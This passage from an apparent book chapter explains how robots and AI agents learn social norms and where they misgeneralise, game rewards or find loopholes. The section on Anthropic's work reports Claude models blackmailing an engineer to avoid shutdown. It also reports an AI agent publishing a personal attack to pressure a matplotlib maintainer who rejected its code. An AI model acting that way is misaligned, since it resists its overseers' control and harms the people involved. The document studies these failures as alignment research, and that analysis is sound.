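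Some of these scores are less absurd than they look. "Take money" could describe an innocent act, since the phrase doesn't specify whose money it is. Helping team-mates does rate above mocking them, and an agent choosing between the two needs only the order to be right. The agents also used raw scores, whereas the published ones are normalised. That may be why GG-mix mostly took the peaceful route in Superhero World, even though shooting the robbers has a slightly higher published average than talking them into surrender.

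But the order is wrong for the meeting, and no agent could fix that with more training. If skipping the meeting earns a better verdict, the re-ranking encourages skipping it. By the first section's test, an agent that follows such a verdict is gaming its specification, because the bad behaviour scores well. The fault began in the classifier, which misgeneralised from correct labels, much like the reward model that gave the robot a high score for blocking the hospital corridor.

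In a separate experiment, the researchers tested the effect of wording by training GG-mix in Superhero World three times, once with each of the three sets of descriptions. The rooms, the actions and their consequences stayed the same. With two of the sets, the agent strongly preferred normative actions. With the third, it mixed normative actions with non-normative ones, including some violent ones, because the classifier had given some of the descriptions the opposite label to the researchers' own.

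The wording is therefore a fragile proxy for the conduct. The agent in these games couldn't exploit it directly, because other people wrote the sentences and the game picked among them. An agent that described its own actions could learn to describe them favourably. A physical robot would need a program to turn its camera footage into sentences, and an accurate sentence could still omit the misconduct, such as "he walked to the counter and paid" for a robot that had jumped the queue.

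The researchers conclude that their own labels generally agree with the crowd workers' when judged by the majority of descriptions. They attribute the sensitivity to phrasing to having outsiders write the descriptions, and take it as a reminder that norms are subjective and that a normative act can sound non-normative depending on how it is described. Going by the majority is reasonable for the Superhero result, where two of the three sets of phrasings worked. It doesn't help with the scores in the table above, which are already averages over the phrasings. More paraphrases of "avoid the meeting" might cancel out some noise, but they can't correct a classifier whose scores are wrong on average.

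They also acknowledge that the strip teaches Western, specifically American, norms, and they don't present these as universal. Another society could train a classifier on its own stories, although suitable collections are rare. They add that nobody should use models trained and tested in text worlds like these in real settings, and that anyone could make the agent antisocial by swapping the two labels. These caveats are fair, but they concern whose manners the classifier learned. Culture doesn't explain the high score for making fun of team-mates, because Gallant wouldn't do that either.

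The two-way label may be part of the problem, because it marks Goofus's behaviour as wrong without including the reason. To add the reason, Al Nahian, Frazier and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Approaches for Principle Prediction in Naturally Occurring Stories*, had people name the principle at stake in 772 panels, sorted the answers into 13 groups such as patience and politeness, and trained a model to predict the group. The model was right 32% of the time from text alone. People who read descriptions of 13 of the panels chose the expected principle first only 14% of the time, compared with about 8% for guessing.

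People can understand the strip and still score low here, because the scoring accepts only one answer. Waiting quietly for a turn, for example, could be patience, respect or politeness. For much the same reason, workers in *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (Al Nahian, Tasrin and colleagues, 2025) agreed only moderately when choosing from a fixed list of 27 principles. The researchers then used GPT-4o to get more consistent labels, and people checked its answers. Consistency is useful for training, but if several principles apply, a model's consistent choice of one doesn't show that it fits best.

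The classifier processes one sentence at a time, and even a perfect list of principles would not change that. Al Nahian and colleagues identified this limitation from the start, since whether an act is appropriate can depend on what came before it. In the thesis proposal *Learning Social Norms from Stories*, Frazier (2022) listed behaviour over time among the main unsolved problems, arguing that nobody can judge conduct from isolated events.

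## Situations the examples did not cover

A robot can learn the wrong rule even when its labels and rewards are correct. If two rules lead to the same actions in every training situation, they earn the same total under any reward function. The examples then underdetermine the rule, and the difference shows only in new situations where the rules call for different actions.

### Three rules that fit one queue

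Suppose a robot has practised in thousands of simulated pharmacies, each with a few people lined up at the counter. It joined the end of the line every time and received full marks. At least three rules would have produced this behaviour:

- *Respect turns*: let everyone who arrived earlier go first.
- *Stand behind people*: stay behind any person who is between you and the counter.
- *Copy the protagonist*: do what the customer in the training stories did, which was to walk in, stand in line, hand over the prescription, pay and leave. Georgia Tech attributed roughly this rule to Quixote.

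The table applies them to three situations that the practice runs left out.

| Situation | Respect turns | Stand behind people | Copy the protagonist |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is next in line when a woman runs in for an adrenaline injector and steps in front of it | Insists on going first | Waits behind the woman | Hands over its prescription, because that comes next in the story |
| The shop is empty | Goes straight to the counter | Goes straight to the counter | Stands in a line of one before going to the counter |
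| Six delivery robots are waiting | Joins the end of the line | Drives past all six | Depends on whether robots count as customers |

In the emergency, the rule the designer presumably intended gives a bad result, while the crudest rule gives a good one by luck. No practice run contained an exception to turn-taking, so the robot had no opportunity to learn one, even though the designer could argue that respecting turns includes an exception for emergencies.

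The queue of robots is harder to judge. Each robot is on an errand for somebody, so driving past six of them makes six people wait longer. But a shop might reasonably decide to serve customers who come in person before machines, and the practice runs can't show which is right either.

Adding empty shops to the training would penalise the robot that stands in line alone, but not the robot that drives past other robots. Each new training situation eliminates only the rules that go wrong in it, and the designer has to think of the situation first.

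When several rules fit the training examples equally well, which one is learned depends on the learning algorithm's *inductive bias*, its tendency to settle on some kinds of rule rather than others. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) list two conditions necessary for an agent to competently pursue the wrong goal. The training must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal in training but not later. They consider both easy to meet in real-world problems.

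They also expect agents to prefer proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that are rewarded more often. "Stand behind people" has both advantages. The robot can detect somebody's back in a single camera image, but to work out whose turn it is, it must remember who came in when. It is also behind somebody at every step in the line, but gets served in its turn only once.

### The coin at the end of the level

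Langosco and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem. The best known used CoinRun, the video game from the first section in which the agent ran past the coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and was the only way to score. The computer-generated training levels varied widely and were full of enemies and obstacles, but the coin was always against the wall at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places for the test, the agent still got past the obstacles, so its skill had carried over even though its goal was wrong.

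The agent could have run to the end of the level because it had learned to go right or because it had learned to go to the wall, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time, which supports "go right". Yet the part of the agent that predicts future reward gave its highest predictions when the agent was touching the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. The part that chooses actions and the part that predicts reward had learned different wrong lessons, so a researcher who inspected only the predictions would have guessed the behaviour wrongly.

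The agent went for the coin far more reliably when even 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level, and the agent learned to find them anywhere. But in a maze where an agent had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's usual location. These results don't show how much variety is enough in general.

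In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line. When later given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it usually went to the gem (89% of 102 trials). This is hard to call a mistake, because nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered. The six robots in the pharmacy present the same difficulty, because their practice runs never showed whether turns belong only to people or to anyone in line.

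Another game rewarded the agent for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. It sometimes even tried to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying. Collecting keys had been a means of opening chests and had become a goal in itself. A robot that must take a numbered ticket before anyone will serve it could plausibly learn to collect tickets as a goal in itself.

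Later work shows that a success rate can easily hide the fault. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, because an agent crossing a level often runs into the coin by accident. The paper suggests that the small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Similarly, a robot with no concept of taking turns could behave correctly in most shops, because the people there are usually standing in a line.

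### The robot that moved too soon

Those agents all played simple games. Song, Jeong and colleagues (*HABIT*, 2026) found a similar fault in a real two-armed robot that worked across a table from a person. They recorded 10,563 sessions (164 hours) in which an operator steered the arms with hand controllers while someone else worked opposite, then trained neural networks to imitate the operator. This training uses no reward, so the strict definition of goal misgeneralisation doesn't apply, but examples used for imitation can be just as ambiguous as examples used in training with rewards.

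In some tasks, the robot has to follow a pointing gesture, for instance by putting a bread roll in whichever of four containers a person points to. In early recordings, the person always pointed immediately after the robot received its instruction. The robot trained on them started to move before anybody had pointed, because moving when the instruction arrived fitted the recordings as well as waiting for the gesture.

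Song and colleagues responded by making the person wait before pointing. For the bread task, they drew the waiting time from five ranges between 0 and 30 seconds and made the same number of recordings for each range. The premature movements stopped. The new policy also waited steadily for gestures that came up to four minutes late, eight times the longest wait in training. Song and colleagues noticed the original fault during development and do not report how often it occurred.

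The remedy still left room for the robot to learn another wrong rule. When they tried the improved robot on the bread task with nobody in the room, it waited for a gesture. It didn't need one, because its instruction gave the container's number. But every recording had included a gesture, so the rule "never move without one" was consistent with them all. This is a real example of the same failure as the imagined robot that queues in an empty shop. Adding recordings made without a person solved the problem, and the robot trained on both kinds did best whether or not somebody was there.

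Song and colleagues also taught the robot to yield. At first, the operators held the arms still when a person reached into the robot's space, and the robot that imitated them often collided with people. The researchers then told the operators to pull the arms back. One of the two models they trained this way yielded in all 43 conflicts while sorting waste with one person. With two people, it avoided a collision in 44 of 46 conflicts. Both collisions happened when the two people moved at once, which no recording had shown. Two collisions are too few for a reliable rate, and the robot may have collided because it lacked the skill to dodge two arms, not because it had learned the wrong rule.

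Some changes did little harm to the robot's social behaviour. This model's average success over six tasks fell from 75.8% to 65.0% when the person wore unfamiliar colours, and to 64.2% when the person had an unfamiliar build, but most of the additional failures came from handling objects badly. Yielding and timing worsened little. The main exception was that the robot followed pointing less reliably when the person had an unfamiliar build. The recordings included deliberately varied clothing and several body types, which probably helps to explain why the social behaviour remained mostly intact.

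### What stories leave out

Stories have the same ambiguity, and they also leave out steps. When storytellers skip an obvious step, Quixote fills it in by learning the most efficient way to the next plot event, as Harrison and Riedl explain. That is useful for getting through doors but can be bad for manners. Stories about a pharmacy might mention standing in line, but few would mention standing far enough back not to overhear the customer at the counter. Standing back adds a step or two when the robot's turn comes, and every unrewarded action loses a point, so the efficient robot would wait right next to the customer.

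Rare events are left out in a different way. Quixote builds on Scheherazade, a story-generating system that DARPA, the US military's research agency, described as suited to topics where people generally agree on the main events. People agree on how to buy cough medicine, but they would agree less on what to do when somebody in the line collapses. Hardly anyone would include a collapse in a story about buying cough medicine, and if one writer in sixty did, Quixote would probably discard the sentence.

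Published fiction has the opposite bias, because authors choose events that are out of the ordinary. A robot trained on novels would encounter plenty of emergencies, but it would also encounter far more murders than it is likely to meet in a pharmacy and few routine situations such as queues.

Culture and period matter too. In *Designing a Moral Machine*, Riedl told Keats that people who write about protagonists tend to express their own culture's beliefs, and expected the volume of literature to filter out the biases of individuals. Averaging cancels errors that differ between authors, but not biases or customs that most of them share. For example, in a shop where customers take a number and sit down, a robot that has learned from stories about standing in line will find no line. It may conclude that the shop is empty and go ahead of everyone.

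Readers also approve of some heroes who break rules. Vice's *If We Don’t Want AI to Be Evil, We Should Teach It* gave the example of Robin Hood, a criminal who is still the good guy. Riedl was uncomfortable with leaving such stories out, because whoever decided which to exclude would be claiming to know better than the rest of society what is right. Riedl trusted the system to find the average behaviour, as with violence on television. Jonathan Moreno, a bioethicist interviewed for the same article, thought some filtering was unavoidable.

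Readers accept Robin Hood's thefts because of whom he robs and why. A system that averages over all thieves loses those conditions, so the average is a poor guide to his case. Keeping the conditions requires enough examples for the system to learn which ones matter.

### The pharmacy agent that stole

Keats reported that Riedl's Quixote agent had a success rate above 90% in pharmacy simulations and had also figured out how to commit "Robin Hood crimes", stealing medicine when the need was urgent and money was short. Keats found this remarkable and compared it to the human capacity to break rules for higher moral ends.

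The original paper on Pharmacy World reports no such theft, and the simulation Harrison and Riedl describe in it has no measure of urgency. They included the weak drugs, which the agent can always buy, because without them an agent that failed to get a prescription could finish only by stealing. Keats mentions a success rate and stories collected from the public, but this paper gives no rate and used a hand-drawn plot, so the magazine report may describe a later experiment.

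Harrison and Riedl anticipated something like it. They wrote that their reward lets the agent depart from the plot "in extreme situations", and that the same mechanism lets it do so to reach a goal more efficiently. In HuffPost, Riedl wrote that story-trained AI could not behave psychotically "except under the most extreme circumstances", and Vice quotes a similar warning from the companion paper, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents*. The magazine's readers may therefore have seen a moral achievement in an act that the researchers counted as a remaining risk.

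The flattering interpretation is defensible. Many people would forgive a penniless parent who stole insulin for a dying child, and would think worse of one who waited politely at the counter and let the child die. An agent that paid whenever it could, and stole only when a life depended on it, would be responding to the features of the situation that matter to these people. If it had learned to do this from stories, that would be the sort of lesson Riedl hoped they could teach.

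The stories themselves could lead the agent to misgeneralise. According to Keats, the agent derived a sequence of standing in line, handing over the prescription and paying the cashier. Such stories fit the rule "get the medicine only by paying" as well as they fit "get the medicine, and pay if you can", and the sequence doesn't show when theft is excusable. An agent that learned the laxer rule would steal whenever its money ran out, so its thefts would resemble Robin Hood's only when the patient happened to be very ill.

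A third explanation is that the reward itself favours stealing, so the agent need not have generalised from anything. In Pharmacy World, the agent loses 1 point for every action that fails to advance the plot, and a run ends early only if it gets home with medicine. Suppose that the agent can't afford anything in the shop, that stealing and walking home takes 10 actions, and that the simulation otherwise stops after 500. The agent then loses 10 points if it steals and 500 if it doesn't. With enough training it will steal, whether the medicine is as urgent as insulin or as minor as hand cream.

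An experimenter would have to vary urgency and money separately to decide between these explanations. All three predict theft when the need is urgent and money is short, which is the only case Keats describes. They differ when money is short but nothing is urgent. A moral agent would then leave without the hand cream, while the other two would take it. The experimenter should also give the agent some lawful alternatives, such as asking the pharmacist for credit, because a considerate person would try those before stealing.

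Without that experiment, the arithmetic seems the most likely explanation. An agent like the one in Pharmacy World learns each point in the plot separately, so it has no obvious way to apply a principle about need from one case to another. If it stole, it had probably practised stealing in that same situation and learned that stealing earned more reward.

### Rules taken from science fiction

In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) used stories as a source of written rules, rather than rewarding an agent for following a plot. They asked a language model to list science fiction works in which a robot or an AI makes an ethical or unethical decision, which produced 824 films, series, novels and scientific books. The model recalled the key moments in each, described the situation and the decision, and made up better and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions with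 53,384 possible answers. The model also wrote more than 13,000 rules that would prevent the bad decisions and allow the good ones.

The researchers assembled these rules into *constitutions*, lists of principles that they add to a language model's instructions. In one method, the model checks each rule in turn for ethical soundness and for overlap with rules already on the list. Building a constitution of 128 rules this way involved rejecting 1,446 rules for overlap and 579, more than a quarter of all those checked, for ethical problems.

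Some of the rules show the bias towards conflict. One, derived from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, forbids a robot from starting violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense". That exception makes sense in a play about a robot uprising, but it would be alarming if a delivery robot applied it to a child who had just kicked it.

The researchers measured alignment by comparing people's judgments of which answers were acceptable with those of Gemini, Google's language model. The adversarial setting adds instructions meant to make the model behave badly.

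| Who decides | Agreement with people | Agreement in the adversarial setting |
|---|---|---|
| The AI or robot in the story | 21.2% | – |
| Gemini alone | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| Gemini with a constitution | 95.8% | 92.3% |

The improvement in the adversarial setting matters most, because a robot in a public place will meet people who try to talk it into behaving badly. The constitutions also scored among the best on a separate test based on real-world images and hospital injury reports, so the rules are useful outside science fiction.

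The evidence is weaker than the size of the collection suggests. People labelled only 264 answers to 51 questions. If every answer counts equally, the rise from 79.4% to 95.8% is a drop from about 54 wrong answers to about 11. The test included only answers that people agreed on, so it left out the dilemmas that divide them. The comparison with fictional machines is also uneven. Sermanet and colleagues scored each fictional machine on the one action it took in the story, usually at the most dramatic point, but scored Gemini on its verdicts about all the options.

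The questions come from the model's memory of the works, which is sometimes wrong. In its version of *The Terminator*, Skynet launches its missiles to preserve life on the planet, but in the film it does so because it sees humans as a threat to itself. Sermanet and colleagues argue that such errors hardly matter, because a dilemma can test judgement even if it misstates its source. That is fair, but it means the benchmark reflects a language model's idea of science fiction more than the literature itself.

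A good score also doesn't show how a robot would act. Each question describes the situation in words, including what is at stake, and lists the options. A robot in a pharmacy has to notice for itself that the woman behind it is gasping, and think of stepping aside. The model loses no points by choosing the considerate answer, while the robots in earlier sections lost points for every second they spent being considerate. A model that picks "wait at the back of the line" may also be controlling a robot that can't detect where the line ends.

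### Stories of good conduct as training material

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, ran into this difference between answering and acting. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that earlier versions of Claude had learned safe conduct almost entirely from conversations. This was enough for conversation, but the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down when researchers gave them tools and put them in fictional dilemmas.

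Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude took such a dilemma for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in those stories. In line with this, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. So they had a model write new fiction in which AIs behave well. Although the stories were not about blackmail or the other temptations in the tests, a model trained on them misbehaved significantly less in those tests than a model given the same later training on conversations but not the stories. Training on a larger collection, which combined such stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

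This is better evidence for Riedl's idea than anything Quixote produced, because the stories changed what the model did in situations unlike those in the stories. The stories account for only part of the larger drop, because the documents contributed too. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) warns more generally that the effects of narrative patterns are hard to separate from those of later alignment training, though the comparison with a model that wasn't trained on the stories helps separate them.

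Work by Kutasov and colleagues bears directly on the problem of one queue and several rules. They trained Claude on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resists temptations very similar to those in the tests, but misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, misconduct fell to about 3%. They then trained Claude on conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faces a dilemma and Claude gives carefully reasoned advice. These conversations worked as well as the best of the earlier examples while using about 1/28 as much text, and the model also behaved better in a broader assessment.

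One possible explanation is that behaviour alone fits many rules. A robot that steps to the back of a line could be following any of them, but the stated reason "I'll wait, because they were here first" rules out most. The examples with reasoning may have been better in other ways too, so this explanation is plausible but unproven. Adding reasons would also help only robots that learn through language. Quixote awards points for an event in a story regardless of any reason the characters give for it.

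Stories can also teach a model things nobody intended. In one experiment from *Story Imprinting*, the characters gave correct, friendly advice about spreadsheets, but the narration described posture and movements that hinted at distaste. After training on these stories, the model chose spreadsheet tasks less often. A story about a pharmacist who serves every customer politely through clenched teeth might therefore teach both good service and a dislike of customers.

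In another experiment, the model picked up habits more readily from characters at universities such as Yale and Cambridge than from otherwise identical characters at less prestigious universities. Such a model copies the characters it most resembles, rather than simply copying the protagonist, and its designers may not know which similarities matter.

New situations continue to expose bad conduct in capable models. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) searched for it in simulations with leading models from six developers, including its own. It also describes a case from outside the laboratory, in which the human maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library, rejected an autonomous AI agent's code. The agent published a personal attack to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Being refused is one of the most common situations that call for manners, but authors have much more to write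 about when a character takes revenge than when a character accepts the refusal well.

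## Remedies and what each one stops

A robot that earns points for good manners can earn more points by creating more occasions for them, as the greeting robot did with the receptionist. One remedy is to write each norm as an explicit rule and subtract points only when the robot breaks it.

### Fines instead of bonuses

In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) switched to penalties for breaking rules after rewards for following them failed. They started with a technique called the *restraining bolt*, which gives an agent extra reward for satisfying a rule. But an agent also satisfies "if you are at a tree, don't cut it" wherever there is no tree, so it earned the extra reward at almost every step and learned to prolong its runs.

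In one worked example, a merchant crosses a small map with a rock, a tree and an area full of bandits. Collecting ore or wood earns 50 points, each item sold at the market earns 100, and a rule forbids cutting the tree. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, a bonus for obeying the rule must exceed about 103 points per step, or the merchant cuts the tree. It must also stay below about 60, or the merchant does better by standing among the bandits for 15 steps and collecting the bonus at each one. No bonus meets both conditions. A fine for cutting the tree must also exceed about 103 points, but it has no upper limit here because standing among the bandits no longer earns anything.

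Fines also repair the greeting robot. Suppose greetings earn nothing, and the robot is fined if it delivers the parcel without having greeted the receptionist. Greeting delays the 10 points for delivery by one step, which reduces their value by 5% when γ is 0.95, so any fine above 0.5 points is enough to make the robot greet. This threshold is the same however far away the recipient is, whereas the size of bonus that worked depended on the length of the corridor. A second greeting would only delay the parcel further, so the robot greets once.

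### Keeping track of a breach

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, combined these *normative restraining bolts* with neural networks. The method has five steps:

1. The designer writes a logical formula for each way of breaking a norm. For "do A whenever B", the breach is a moment when B is true and A isn't. For a norm with a deadline, the breach is reaching the deadline without having done A.
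2. Software converts each formula into an *automaton*, a small set of states with rules for moving between them, which keeps track of what has happened so far.
3. At every step, a *labelling function* supplies the facts that are currently true, such as "somebody who arrived earlier is still waiting", and the automaton moves accordingly.
4. If the automaton reaches its final state, the agent pays that norm's fine. Its reward for the step is the task reward minus the fines for all the norms it has just broken.
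5. The automaton then resets, so that it can detect the next breach. If the norm requires the agent to keep something up, the automaton goes back only one state, and the agent keeps paying until it stops.

The agent also receives the state of every automaton as an input, so it can tell when a greeting is still due, much as Quixote's agent knew where it was in the plot.

Because these are penalties rather than absolute limits, an agent will still break a norm if the task reward exceeds the penalty. The designer has to set the penalties high enough, and that gets difficult when norms conflict.

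### When norms collide, and after one is broken

Neufeld and colleagues tested their method in a small version of Pac-Man, where eating a ghost earns 200 points. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts, while the "hungry" norm requires the agent to eat one before its score reaches 100, so the agent can't obey both and still get past 100 points.

A strict order of priority would settle such conflicts, but it can paralyse the agent. Their example is a self-driving car whose first priority is avoiding collisions. Since every trip carries some risk, the car never leaves the garage, which is the freezing robot problem again. So they tried 100 combinations of fines for each set of norms, from 50 to 5,000 points each, and scored the resulting agents by

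share of the maximum game score + Σ bʷ × (share of possible breaches avoided)

where w is the norm's rank and b is 10, so a norm one rank higher counts ten times as much. A large improvement on a minor norm can then outweigh a slight decline on a major one.

They trained agents with two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO. "Hungry" had priority over "vegan" when both applied.

| Norms in force | Algorithm | Ghosts eaten per game | Games that broke "hungry" | Games won |
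|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 73% | 85% |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.005 | – | 89% |
| Vegan and hungry | PPO | 1.03 | 4% | 82% |
| Vegan and hungry | DQN | 0.09 | 41% | 18% |
| Vegan, hungry and the pause | PPO | 1.10 | 3% | 90% |

The PPO agent handled the conflict almost perfectly, since one ghost per game is the fewest that satisfies "hungry". The DQN agent did badly. The figures imply that in about half of its games it neither ate a ghost nor broke "hungry", which is possible only if its score never reached 100. It may just have died early, but an agent can always avoid breaking a norm with a deadline by never reaching the deadline. For example, a robot that must greet someone before delivering a parcel breaks no norm if it never delivers the parcel.

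The pause in the last row is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, a duty that arises when the agent breaks another norm. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives the example of a robot that should keep a medicine cabinet full and order more if it isn't. In Pac-Man, an agent that ate a ghost had to give up a turn, and the PPO agent failed to do so only about three times in a thousand games.

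Polite conduct includes many duties that arise only after another duty has been broken, such as apologising, and it is easy to set the penalties for them badly. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) used a theorem prover to decide which actions to punish and gave every forbidden action the same penalty. Neufeld noted that an agent that had neglected its first duty then had no reason to perform the second. A robot that bumped into someone would receive the same penalty whether it apologised or drove off. Penalising each breach separately gives driving off the larger total penalty. A bonus for apologising would make things worse, since the robot could earn it only by bumping into people.

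Finding the right fines takes a lot of computation. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan treated each norm as a separate objective and calculated the fines that would enforce a given order of the norms. This took up to 256 gigabytes of memory for two norms in a small world, so the later Pac-Man study used trial and error instead.

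### Exceptions that a robot can bring about

Most norms have exceptions, and an agent may have an incentive to trigger them. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this *norm avoidance*. In one example, a driverless tram is allowed to exceed the speed limit only when it is late. It waits at a busy stop to pick up more passengers, which makes it late, and then speeds. A delivery robot allowed to skip the queue when its parcel is urgent could dawdle until the parcel became urgent.

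Alcaraz considers norm avoidance different from reward hacking because the agent accomplishes its task. Norm avoidance still meets the first section's test for specification gaming, since the tram scores higher under the rules as written than a tram that leaves on time.

The proposed fix holds an agent responsible for an exception if another available action would have made the exception less likely. The agent keeps separate estimates of how much each action will lead to:

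- outright violations
- uses of exceptions for which it was responsible
- goals reached
- other departures from the norms
- ordinary reward

It compares actions by these estimates in that order, using each later one only to break ties left by the earlier ones. The fullest version also lets an agent use an exception that it caused while pursuing another legitimate goal.

Alcaraz tested this on six tiny worlds with a few choices each. An agent that simply maximised reward behaved correctly in one world, an agent with a basic version of the fix in four, and an agent with the fullest version in all six. These results are a proof of concept, because the worlds contained no chance events and Alcaraz designed both the tests and the fix. In a world with chance events, the strict ordering could keep the tram in its depot, as it kept the car in the garage. Alcaraz suggests allowing a margin of tolerance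 in such worlds.

### Rules learned from watching

*Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (Scheutz and Little, 2025) uses rules that no amount of reward can override. An agent shopping in a simulated supermarket learns these rules from demonstrations by other agents that follow the store's norms. If all the demonstrators did the same thing in a given state, the agent treats that action as obligatory. If they did different things, it treats each of those actions as permitted. It treats all other actions as forbidden, and uses reinforcement learning only to choose among the permitted ones.

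In one experiment, the agent had to fetch a shopping basket after watching 1,000 demonstrations. Of the 349 positions where it had to make a decision, 278 had a single obligatory action. It fetched the basket nearly every time from the start of training, while an ordinary agent needed about 1,500 practice runs to become reliable. Scheutz and Little report that their agent broke no norms even while learning. An ordinary agent learning a whole shopping trip could break more than 50 in a single early run.

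But the demonstrators were programs too, trained with a 50-point penalty for every breach that the simulator's monitors detected, so the norms in their demonstrations came from the monitors. In the basket task, the agent's state also included only its position, so a move would remain obligatory even if a customer stood in the way, and waiting would be forbidden.

Scheutz and Little acknowledge that demonstrators may all do something because it is quickest rather than because a norm requires it. They also compared two complete shopping trips and extracted broader duties to have a basket, put food in it, pay, and leave. One shopper had bought chicken and the other lettuce. If both had bought chicken, the procedure could have made buying it a duty too, which is the same problem as several rules fitting one queue. If a chance event puts the agent somewhere no demonstrator went, the agent has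 no rule for getting out.

### Whoever labels the situation

All of these methods depend on a correct description of the situation. In Pac-Man, the game supplies the labels, so the automaton always receives the fact that the agent has or hasn't eaten a ghost. A robot has no sensor that directly detects whether a customer was there first. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that object detection could provide labels in the real world, but warn that a faulty detector would lead to missed and undeserved penalties.

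A designer can compensate for random misses by raising the fine. If a detector randomly overlooks 30% of the merchant's tree-cutting, the average fine is 70% of the stated one, so the stated fine has to rise from 103 to about 147 points. Systematic misses are much worse because a larger fine doesn't help. If a detector never recognises people in chairs as waiting, the robot is never fined for pushing in front of them. It will learn to do so if that saves time, and the count of breaches will stay at zero.

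Explicit norms prevent the loops that bonuses cause, and anyone can read and object to them. But the designer's proxy remains, now in the labels instead of the reward.

### Overruling the robot as it acts

A designer can also leave the reward unchanged and correct the robot's choices after training. Policy shaping with the comic-strip classifier happened during training. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* applies a similar idea to agents that are already trained, without retraining them.

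The agents play text adventures from MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 games in which every choice has labels for conduct such as lying, stealing and killing. The researchers first trained an agent on each of ten games to earn as many points as possible. They then trained classifiers on other games to recognise each kind of misconduct. During play, the probability of choosing an action becomes

(1 − α) × (probability from the agent) + α × (probability from the classifier)

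where α is between 0 and 1, and the classifier gives higher probabilities to actions that seem free of the chosen misconduct. In the table, points are a percentage of those available, and an agent that plays at random scores 100 for misconduct. The shaped agents in the killing column used the classifier for killing. Their figures for all misconduct are averages over agents that each avoided one kind.

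| Agent | Points | All misconduct | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 162 |
| The same, shaped with α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 101 |
| The same, shaped with α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 50 |
| Penalised for harm during training | 27.7 | 106 | 102 |
| Shaped with the true labels | 13.1 | 82 | 30 |

At full strength, the classifier halved killing compared with random play and reduced other targeted kinds of misconduct, but the agent earned no more points than one choosing at random. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* concludes that its method outperforms shaping during training. At full strength it does reduce misconduct more, but it doesn't achieve a better trade-off between misconduct and points. With α at 0.2, agents using its method scored 106 for misconduct and 19.2 for points, while the agent penalised during training had the same level of misconduct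 and earned 44% more points.

The formula helps to explain the large loss in task performance. Blending the probabilities is equivalent to drawing each action from the classifier with probability α, and the classifier ignores the task. Shaping also makes rudeness rarer without ruling it out. Suppose a robot would push through a doorway 95% of the time and the classifier gives pushing a probability of 5%. With α at 0.8, the robot still pushes 23% of the time.

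A filter such as the *normative supervisor* that Neufeld built on would be stricter. It removes every forbidden action before the agent chooses, and if no actions are left, it recommends the ones that violate the norms least. But somebody has to write the norms down, while a classifier needs only labelled examples.

These classifiers raised many false alarms. They caught about 90% of misconduct on average, but misconduct is rare, and the published figures imply that only about 6% of the choices flagged as stealing involved stealing. Because the agent compares its options, a false alarm does no harm if it applies equally to all of them, but one that applies to a single harmless option needlessly steers the agent away from it.

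Run-time shaping is attractive for robots because a hospital and a warehouse could use the same robot with different settings. But the settings can also increase misconduct. When the researchers steered the agent that had been penalised for harm *towards* misconduct, its score for killing rose from 102 to 163, about the level of the agent trained only for points. Anyone with access to a polite robot's settings could do something similar.

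### Treating the written reward as a clue

Neither fines nor classifiers help with a situation that nobody thought of. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that the robot should treat its written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and only in the kind of situation the designer had in mind. They assume that designers tend to choose rewards that work well in training:

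P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true total earned in training)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β measures how good the designer is at choosing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' rule to infer from the written reward which true rewards the designer might have intended.

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points on arrival and loses 1 for each step. In the training building, the direct route takes 4 steps, 2 of them across a rug, and the route around it takes 6. The reward has no penalty for crossing rugs, so the robot takes the direct route. The robot is then moved to a building with the same layout, but with a floor that a cleaner has just mopped in place of the rug.

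For each surface, the robot considers two possibilities: that driving on it doesn't matter, or that each step on it should lose the robot 5 points. The direct route is truly worth 6 points if the surface doesn't matter and −4 if it does. The detour is worth 4 points in both cases.

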